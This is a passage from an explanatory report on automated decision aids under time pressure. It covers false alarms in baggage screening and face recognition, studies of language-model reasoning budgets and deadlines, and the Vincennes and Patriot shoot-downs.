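| Bags with a threat | 30 | 30 |
| Bags without a threat | 30 | 29,970 |
| Correct alarms | 29 | 29 |
| Misses | 1 | 1 |
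| False alarms | 8 | 7,992 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 78% | 0.4% |

In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and p the share of cases with a threat (the base rate), then:

Share of alarms that are correct = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. Even with a perfect hit rate, only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the aid would have to raise a false alarm on only about one harmless bag in a thousand, instead of more than one in four.

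The alarms at this checkpoint are still informative. An alarm raises the chance that a bag contains a threat from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 277, and no alarm lowers it to about 1 in 22,000. But more than 99% of flagged bags contain no threat, so a screener who learned from experience to ignore the alarms would seem to be right.

Live face recognition has the same problem, because cameras scan crowds in which very few people are on a police watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), found that one system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist of 18,000 images and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 other people. If one passer-by in 10,000 were on the list, about a third of the alerts would be correct. Guidance from the College of Policing suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000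 for most deployments. At that limit, with the same recognition rate and the same share of passers-by on the list, about 8% of alerts would be correct.

A very low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee that an aid is useful either. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial and got only one false match. But the trial cost £320,000 and didn't lead directly to any arrests.

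### Cases unlike the training data

Software learns whatever patterns separate its training examples, including patterns that exist only in those examples. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a classifier on X-rays from two American hospital systems. When compared on pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, the classifier gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score about 93% of the time at those hospitals, but only about 82% of the time at a third system.

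Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one of the original hospital systems than in those from the other. The researchers showed that software could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so the classifier could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. That clue worked as long as the X-rays came from the same two hospital systems.

Specialists call such a change in the cases a distribution shift. In face recognition, it often comes from the photographs. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution within which the software works reliably. In one of his examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels, too small to show a face properly, scored highly as a match with a photograph of a different person. He recommends keeping such images out of the software.

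Inspectors found police officers submitting unsuitable images, such as blurred photographs and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of the inspection. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's tests posed for pictures that were in focus and showed their eyes. The tests are therefore good evidence of what an algorithm can do with a clear photograph, but much weaker evidence of what it can do with a blurred figure on a security camera.

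### How accurate is face recognition now?

The 2019 audit is a poor guide to the best current algorithms because NIST has measured large gains since then. Grother says the remaining errors come from very poor images, ageing over many years, children and injuries. In one demonstration, he added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms could find it using a photograph of him in full profile taken ten years later.

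Face recognition software still has difficulty with ageing when the first photograph shows a young teenager. An algorithm from 2024 failed to recognise 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men photographed at that age and again ten years later. Grother nevertheless considers software far better than people at recognising strangers, especially when people are hurried or tired. People may do better than software with faces they know well, and with twins and siblings.

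The National Physical Laboratory has tested several algorithms with the same group of volunteers, including the three in the table below. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the algorithm the Home Office chose for its new face-matching service. The thresholds are on different scales, so they cannot be compared.

| Algorithm and use | Threshold | True matches found | False positives | Differences between groups |
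|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, current police database | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | Large, by ethnicity, sex and age |
| Idemia, new Home Office service | 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0% | None |
| Corsight, live cameras | 55 | 89% | 0.017% | None statistically significant |

The Idemia result is remarkable, but it depends on the threshold. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 95% of true matches overall, but 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for white people and 92.5% for Black people. At a much lower threshold, 5% of searches produced false positives, and these were most common for people in their twenties. The test was also easier than police work because it used clear photographs and a much smaller database. It had only about 100 to 170 volunteers from each of the three main ethnic groups.

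The Corsight result needs a different caution because only three volunteers set off a false alert at threshold 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images. That is too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between groups. At threshold 50, where there were more false alerts, the differences were statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the system inequitable for a watchlist of 18,000.

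Not all algorithms have improved equally. Grother's slides include a case in which about one search in 16 for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Agencies may also keep using old software after better versions are available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that newer versions of Cognitec's software produced fewer false matches for the worst-affected group than the version the police were running.

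### The same error every time

A classifier with fixed settings gives the same image the same score every time, without the random variation of human decisions. But it may give a different answer for a new photograph of the same face.

A second copy of the same software, given the same image, misses the same threats as the first, but a second person usually catches some that the first person missed. If two screeners each miss 10% of threats and their errors are independent, only 1% of threats will get past both. Human errors are never fully independent, because some threats are hard for everyone, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

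An automated aid repeats its flaws, which makes them easier to find when someone has many cases with known answers. The National Physical Laboratory could run thousands of searches in a batch, examine the results at several thresholds and break them down by ethnicity, sex and age. It would have to test a police officer for weeks to learn as much, and fatigue or practice would change the officer's results. It would also learn little about the next officer. A correction to software can reach every user at once, as the police showed when they changed the threshold nationally and changed it back a month later.

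But someone has to run the test and then act on the result. The UK government commissioned its testing in late 2023. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to the government's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the final report followed in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard of the bias only in late November 2025, about a week before the Home Office published the results. Inspectors reported in November 2026, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem, that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

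The flaw recurs wherever people use the software. UK forces run about 25,000 searches of the police database a month, all with one algorithm, so an error in one search in a hundred would affect 250 searches a month. The errors also fall on some people more than others. Someone whose custody photograph resembles many other faces can repeatedly turn up as a possible suspect, in investigations by forces that have no contact with one another.

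The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in many of its shops to spot alleged shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how false matches led staff to confront customers, ban some of them and search an 11-year-old girl. False alarms were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The same source reports that, by March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had followed face recognition errors.

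Misses can do even more damage because they prompt no complaints. A customer wrongly accused of theft will probably object, but nobody reports a bomb that an aid missed until it explodes. A smuggler can't count on meeting a tired screener, but one who finds a way to pack a weapon that the software always misses can use that method at every airport with the same software.

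## Do AI models judge worse when they have less time to reason?

Unlike most other decision aids, a language model can spend longer on a hard question than on an easy one. It generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer, often in hundreds or thousands of tokens. Each token takes time, so a deadline can cut short a model's reasoning as well as a person's. Extra working often helps with mathematics and programming, but the most direct test so far found no sign that it makes a model's judgements less biased.

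### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Computer scientists were studying how programs could handle deadlines long before language models existed. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time and sometimes very little. If its program needs three seconds to produce any answer and the robot has only two, the robot has to carry out a default reaction instead.

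Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which can stop whenever time runs out and still return an answer. The answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. For example, a route planner might find a passable route almost at once and then keep looking for shorter ones.

If time is costly but there is no fixed deadline, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked one out around 1990: keep computing only while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the time. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of their work, gives a formula that amounts to this:

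Value of a computation = expected benefit − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a program must choose between option A, which is worth 50 points, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 30 or 60. B is worth 45 on average, so without further computation the program should choose A. If it first works out B's true value, it will choose B for 60 points half the time and A for 50 the other half, an average of 55. The computation is worth doing if the delay loses fewer than 5 points. If B could only be worth 30 or 49, the computation would be useless however quick it was, because the program would choose A either way.

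A program usually has to estimate how much a computation will help before running it. One shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that this tends to make a program stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations, and each one can look worthless by itself.

They also show that the best policy may have no limit on how long it runs. In their example, a program compares an action that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If simulations take little enough computing time, the program should keep simulating the second action while the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one, so a run of mixed results can delay the decision for a long time. This rule is close to the accumulation model of human choice.

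### Reasoning budgets

A reasoning budget limits how much text a language model can generate before it answers. Users usually set it as a maximum number of tokens or as a level of effort. Within that limit, the model normally determines when to stop, which is much the same problem that Russell and Wefald's program had to solve.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) recorded models' full reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, then cut it off at points from 10% to 90% of the way through and made the models answer. Answers tended to be more accurate when the cut came later. But after an early cut, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer, so limiting reasoning doesn't guarantee a quick response.

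Models are not good at stopping when further reasoning is no longer useful. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) gives an example in which a model reached the right answer in 500 tokens and then generated another 452. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a controller that can accept a model's intermediate answer and cancel the rest of its reasoning. On 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, and the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652. Of the 369 answers the controller stopped early, 25 were wrong, and letting the model continue would have corrected only two of them.

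### More reasoning, the same biases

According to dual-process theory, slow thinking corrects the biases of people's fast reactions. If a model's reasoning works the same way, its biases should shrink as it reasons for longer. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this with 30 short vignettes about management decisions, five for each of six biases.

Each vignette has a plain version and a version with a feature that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. The model picks an answer from a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options. Kraishan ran each version ten times and calculated:

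Bias score = (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

The score is positive if the answer moved in the direction the bias predicts for people and negative if it moved the other way, which requires reversing the sign for some vignettes. On an 11-point scale, a move from 4.0 to 5.6 scores 0.16 if the bias predicts a higher answer.

Kraishan's experiment covered seven models from four families and took 12,350 calls. It compared reasoning models with versions that answered directly, and requested budgets of zero, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The models often used a very different number of tokens from the number requested.

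| Budget requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude kept within its budgets but never came close to using up the larger ones. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests converted all three positive budgets into the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a budget of zero, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's responses exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased Claude's average reasoning by only about 40% and the other models' by less than 10%. Kraishan therefore based the main analysis on the number of tokens the models used.

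The reasoning models were no less biased than the ones that answered directly. Their answers moved slightly more, by 0.031 on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more tokens. The clearest evidence comes from Claude, because the same model ranged from no reasoning to several hundred tokens, and the overall size of its biases hardly changed.

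The direction of the biases was more surprising.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Give estimates too close to a number they have just seen | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same options are worded as gains or losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
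| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing plan because they chose it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Judge events more likely if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people and leaned the opposite way on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. A reversed framing effect is still a bias because the wording changed the answer, but a test designed to detect only the human pattern would miss it.

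Each bias had only five vignettes, so a few unusual ones could change an average a lot. Only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

The loss aversion score is also hard to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who chose the highest average payoff would produce the same reversal. If the models did this, some of their largest "biases" were sensible choices. Loss aversion accounts for roughly a third of the average movement across all the vignettes, so the overall comparison is a rather imprecise measure of error. The anchoring result does not have this problem, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring either.

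Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five vignettes. The reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant.

None of these models had a deadline, and the average length of their reasoning never went far beyond 3,000 tokens on any vignette. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of extra reasoning doesn't remove these biases, but much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

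### Better answers that arrive too late

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied models making decisions in a simulated laboratory, where each step has a fixed time. The model sees measurements of a sample, such as a piece of optical fibre, and accepts it, rejects it or, in some tests, continues working on it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1 and rejecting earns nothing, apart from tiny deductions for time. The researchers designed the simulation, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. Decision regret is how much worse the model's choices are, on average, than the best ones.

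When time didn't count, reasoning helped a lot. Over 1,200 decisions, Claude Haiku 5.5 had a regret of 0.268 when it answered directly and 0.057 when it reasoned first. Most of the regret from direct answers (0.189) came from choosing to continue when the model should have accepted the sample. There was no time left for further work, but the model had to infer this from the durations it was given. Raising the reasoning effort brought no further detectable improvement.

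They then allowed only "accept" and "reject" and imposed deadlines. Haiku typically took 2.06 seconds with reasoning and 0.88 without. With a 60-second deadline, reasoning earned 0.123 more points per decision than answering directly, but with a 2.1-second deadline it earned only 0.005 more.

The researchers collected answers to 1,200 new decisions with 60 seconds allowed, then checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline. They did this because generating a new answer at each deadline might have changed the quality of the answers as well as their speed. Only 45% of the reasoning mode's answers would have met the deadline. On average, those answers were worth 0.051 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones were worth 0.251 points more, about five times as much.

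Haiku's reasoning mode lets the model decide how much to reason, and 96% of its on-time answers used no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens were worth 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. The deadline therefore removed most of the answers that involved reasoning.

This creates a trap for anyone who measures speed and quality separately. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 on average and half arrive in time. It seems natural to multiply the two and expect 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the model delivers only half of 0.05, or 0.025. When every answer is valid, the size of the mistake is:

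Overestimate = share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

In the example, the overestimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. It is the negative of the covariance between whether an answer arrives on time and how valuable it is. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and here it is negative because the valuable answers tend to be late. If all answers arrive on time, or none do, the overestimate is zero.

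For Haiku, the formula gives 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. This is the gap between the value predicted by multiplying the averages, 0.073 per decision, and the value the model delivered, 0.023. Some of the gap arises because the test mixed different kinds of decision. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared only similar decisions, the predicted value was still about twice the value delivered.

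Answering directly delivered about 0.048, twice as much as reasoning. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, reasoning came out slightly ahead, though not reliably, and the overestimate reappeared. Harder cases may both take longer and offer more to gain, so the results don't show how much of the late answers' value came from the reasoning.

### When the answer misses the deadline

The simulated laboratory rejects a sample by default if the model doesn't answer in time. Answering "reject" therefore has the same result as not answering, and the model is useful only when it accepts a good sample before the deadline. In one case, a sample had a 99.98% chance of being good. The model rejected it when answering directly and accepted it after reasoning, but the acceptance missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the system rejected the sample anyway.

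Rejecting a sample when an answer is late is a safe fallback because it can waste a good sample but never lets a bad one through. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted the sample instead. Late answers then did far more harm, and at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds, multiplying the averages now understated the advantage of reasoning. Only the fallback had changed, so judging the value of an aid's speed requires knowing what the system does when an answer is late.

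The time available also depends on how busy the computer is. In another test, the researchers ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. With 8 requests at once, 79.2% of the reasoned answers arrived in time. With 56, only 1.4% did. The processor's total output had tripled, which might look like good performance, but each answer came out at about half the speed. A rough limit on the length of an answer is:

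Tokens available ≤ tokens per second × (deadline − time until the first token)

Under the heavy load, the first token took about 10 seconds to arrive and later tokens came at about 17 per second, which left time for roughly 600 tokens before the deadline. The typical reasoned answer needed about 1,260. Direct answers were seven tokens long, and all arrived in time under both loads.

A system can also request a direct answer and a reasoned one together, and use the direct one only if the reasoned one is late, something like an anytime algorithm. When Barazandeh and colleagues tried this rule on recorded answers, it did slightly better than the better single mode at each deadline, by an average of 0.008 points per decision, but cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

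A stronger model had less to gain from reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a regret of 0.062 when it answered directly and 0.047 when it reasoned, but the researchers could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. They also found no reliable effect of the deadline on the advantage of reasoning. Sonnet's direct answers were already about as good as Haiku's reasoned ones, although the two models faced different decisions.

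A more capable model can still do worse under a deadline. The researchers also compared several models on decisions they had sorted by difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 made the best choice on 88% of the hard decisions, but its typical response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones. Across all difficulty levels, its answers were worth 0.454 with no deadline and 0.047 with a 2.1-second deadline. Sonnet answering directly did best at that deadline, with answers worth 0.284.

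### Telling a model to hurry

Giving a model less time is different from telling it that time is short. When Barazandeh and colleagues tested late answers, the prompt allowed 60 seconds, so it gave the model no reason to answer quickly. In a separate check with Haiku and Opus, stating the real deadline in the prompt changed the value delivered by an estimated 0.02 at most, though the true effect could be larger.

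Some models shorten their answers when the user sounds rushed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six models 2,017 questions, with and without a message such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With the message, answers were about 11% shorter on common-sense questions, 8% shorter on school mathematics and 5% shorter on difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the common-sense and mathematics questions, and mostly rose a little on the science questions.

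The effect can be much worse when the instruction arrives while a model is already reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted models to tell them to answer faster. The models generally did so, but on harder mathematics and programming problems some immediately stopped reasoning and gave wrong answers. The researchers call this "panic", and it accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the instruction came 30% of the way through the reasoning.

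These results are compatible, because a model that trims a tenth of its reasoning loses much less than one that drops the rest of it. The two experiments also used different models. A designer who adds "be quick" to a prompt should check how much reasoning the model leaves out, and on which questions.

### Keeping track of time

A model may also have to keep track of time for itself. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of models negotiate a job offer, one as the manager and the other as the candidate. Each pair had four, five or six minutes to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech. The instructions explained this, but the models had no clock.

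Pairs of GPT-5.1 models (the version then used for ChatGPT) reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when each message also included the time left. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the models were far more likely to accept them with the countdown.

The model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when it had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, so the low figures don't mean that it was bad at negotiating. Without the countdown, its messages averaged 93 words, or 37 seconds each. Five messages of that length would take just over three minutes, plus the time to generate them, so even the shortest time limit was probably long enough for a deal.

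But not knowing the time was only part of the problem. Repeatedly telling the model that the deadline was approaching, without saying how much time was left, led to even more deals than the countdown did. Knowing how many seconds remain helps only if it makes the model more willing to settle, and the note prompted that directly.

In another test, Sehgal and colleagues told the models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The results varied greatly.

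| Model | Deals when told the limit once | Deals when told to track time | Deals when shown the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT version) | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The main comparison covered ten models or settings, and the countdown produced a statistically reliable improvement in only five. Some of the others made almost no deals under any condition, so their results are weak evidence about awareness of time. The study also had no human negotiators, and people who hear a time limit once and have no clock might lose track of it too.

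Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about models' sense of time, but their tests of it were easier. In one, models judged which of two finished responses had taken longer to generate, and were right 67% to 92% of the time without any hints. They could do this by comparing the responses' lengths. In another, models searched a grid for a bomb while a countdown fell as they reasoned, for example by five seconds for every 500 tokens. Some wrote less as time ran down, but the display showed the remaining seconds at every step, so they did not have to keep track themselves.

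Reasoning can also use up the time a model has to act. In the negotiations, Qwen3-8B made deals about 31% of the time with its reasoning switched off, with or without the countdown. With reasoning switched on, it generated about 2,500 tokens before each message and ran out of time after very few turns. It then made no deals when it was told the time limit only once, and made deals 3% of the time with the countdown.

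## What went wrong when missile crews had minutes or seconds to decide?

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait, a ground unit that defends against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The cruiser and battery crews both had an automated aid and very little time to decide. The Vincennes's computers tracked the airliner correctly, but crew members misreported what it was doing. In Kuwait the error began with the computer, which misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the battery crew acted on it.

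### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers and displays to track many ships and aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructs the flight second by second from the ship's data tapes and compares the tapes with what the crew remembered.

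That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military flights, and its normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time before firing | Aircraft's recorded position | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
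| 3–4 minutes | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet | An operator announces a possible F-14 fighter |
| 2–3 minutes | 29 miles away, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 to its commander; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 1–2 minutes | 20 miles away, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire while the crew sends more warnings |
| 20–30 seconds | About 14 miles away, about 12,000 feet | An operator reports that it is losing height |
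| 0 | About 12 miles away, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 38 seconds after | 8 miles away, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he was directing the gun battle for most of that time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited. He didn't think he could let it get much closer than 10 miles, because Iranian aircraft could launch one type of missile from 13 miles and his own defences worked less well at close range. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

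Operators could confirm at a glance that an aircraft was climbing, because their consoles displayed the altitude of any aircraft they selected. But the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude. One operator checked a timetable of commercial flights, which listed the airliner for 27 minutes earlier. The crew couldn't quickly call air traffic control, because the ship's only radio for civilian frequencies was set to the distress channel and retuning it could take an hour. No friendly aircraft was close enough for its crew to take a look.

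### How a climbing airliner became a descending fighter

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The airliner replied throughout in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But one operator's display briefly showed a Mode II reply, which the airliner had no equipment to send, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

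That display picked up replies from an area that the operator had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but did not move the area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield.

The crew already had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas about a week before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A standing order required operators to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which built something like a starting-point bias into the procedure. After the shoot-down, Crist said he would have that order corrected.

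After one operator announced an F-14, another labeled the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen, so one man's guess now looked like information from the system. When an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the identification did not change.

Much of the remaining evidence was as consistent with an airliner as with a fighter. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, but the briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. The pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, because he was busy with take-off and with two control centres. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled that day, while F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. Those counts understate the danger, since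 Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April, but they are a reason to take "possible COMAIR" seriously.

The second mistake was about the aircraft's height. In the last half minute, one operator, the tactical information coordinator, repeatedly reported that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. At least three things could explain this.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack. He used every gap on the ship's internal circuit to give updates, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The explanation is plausible, but the two specialists joined the investigation only after the hearings had closed and inferred a state of mind from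 testimony.

Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have confused the aircraft's altitude on his console with its distance, which really was falling, or that listeners may have mistaken a distance for an altitude. This could have happened together with scenario fulfilment, because people expecting an attack would be less likely to question a falling number.

The third explanation involves a track number, the label Aegis uses to tell aircraft apart. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. Soon afterwards, 4474 belonged to an American naval aircraft coming in to land far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong plane descending.

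The tapes give this some support, because one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, between one and two minutes before the firing. But the coordinator remembered noticing the change of number, and 4474 had disappeared from the system by about the time he began reporting a descent. Someone else may have got the idea of a descent from the old number, but it doesn't explain the coordinator's own reports well.

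Some memories of a descent probably came from after the missiles hit. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing or impact, but the tapes show more than 12,000 feet at that point. The wreckage fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the first hit, and Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered that later altitude. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared made a similar mistake, but here the crew's memories could be checked against a recording.

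The ship's report gave the false height and a speed of 445 knots, about 510 miles per hour. The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour and was outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

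Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably didn't decide the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft was already flying straight at Rogers during a battle, and a climbing aircraft could still attack. Crowe's argument is a reasonable account of the captain's duty, but it nearly makes an airliner responsible for proving that it is harmless.

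### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. They state that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, claims the opposite, that Aegis identified the plane as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

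The investigation supports neither claim. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, course, speed, steady climb and Mode III code. It did not classify the aircraft as civilian or military, and Crowe wrote that its makers had never advertised that it could identify aircraft types. People supplied the labels "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14". The military code appeared on a display, but the main system never connected it with the airliner.

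Kahn and colleagues' claim would be accurate if it said that Aegis held correct data that fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter. The case does not show algorithm aversion, because that requires rejecting advice, and Aegis gave the crew no advice about what the aircraft was. Rogers's main adviser on air threats accepted the descent reports from colleagues he trusted. Crist criticised him for not checking the console in front of him, where a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

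### One minute at the Patriot battery

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq at 2:48 a.m. local time and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

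The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the computer misclassified the jet as a missile. The computer classified targets by their flight path and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world and were broad enough to fit a jet beginning its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

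The Tornado's IFF was not working, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

When the crew queried the aircraft, they were repeating a test that the computer had already taken into account. The lack of a reply therefore added almost no new evidence, though it may have felt like confirmation. A useful second check would have needed a different source of evidence, such as a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The crew had no such picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

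They could also have waited, though that would have been dangerous if the symbol had been correct. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The rules of engagement also allowed them to fire in self-defence.

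*Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005) reviewed the Patriot's record in Iraq for the US Secretary of Defense. It found that the system was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, a design that suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low false alarm rate was dangerous. Automated aids for baggage screening have the same problem when almost every bag is harmless.

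### Human error or automation bias?

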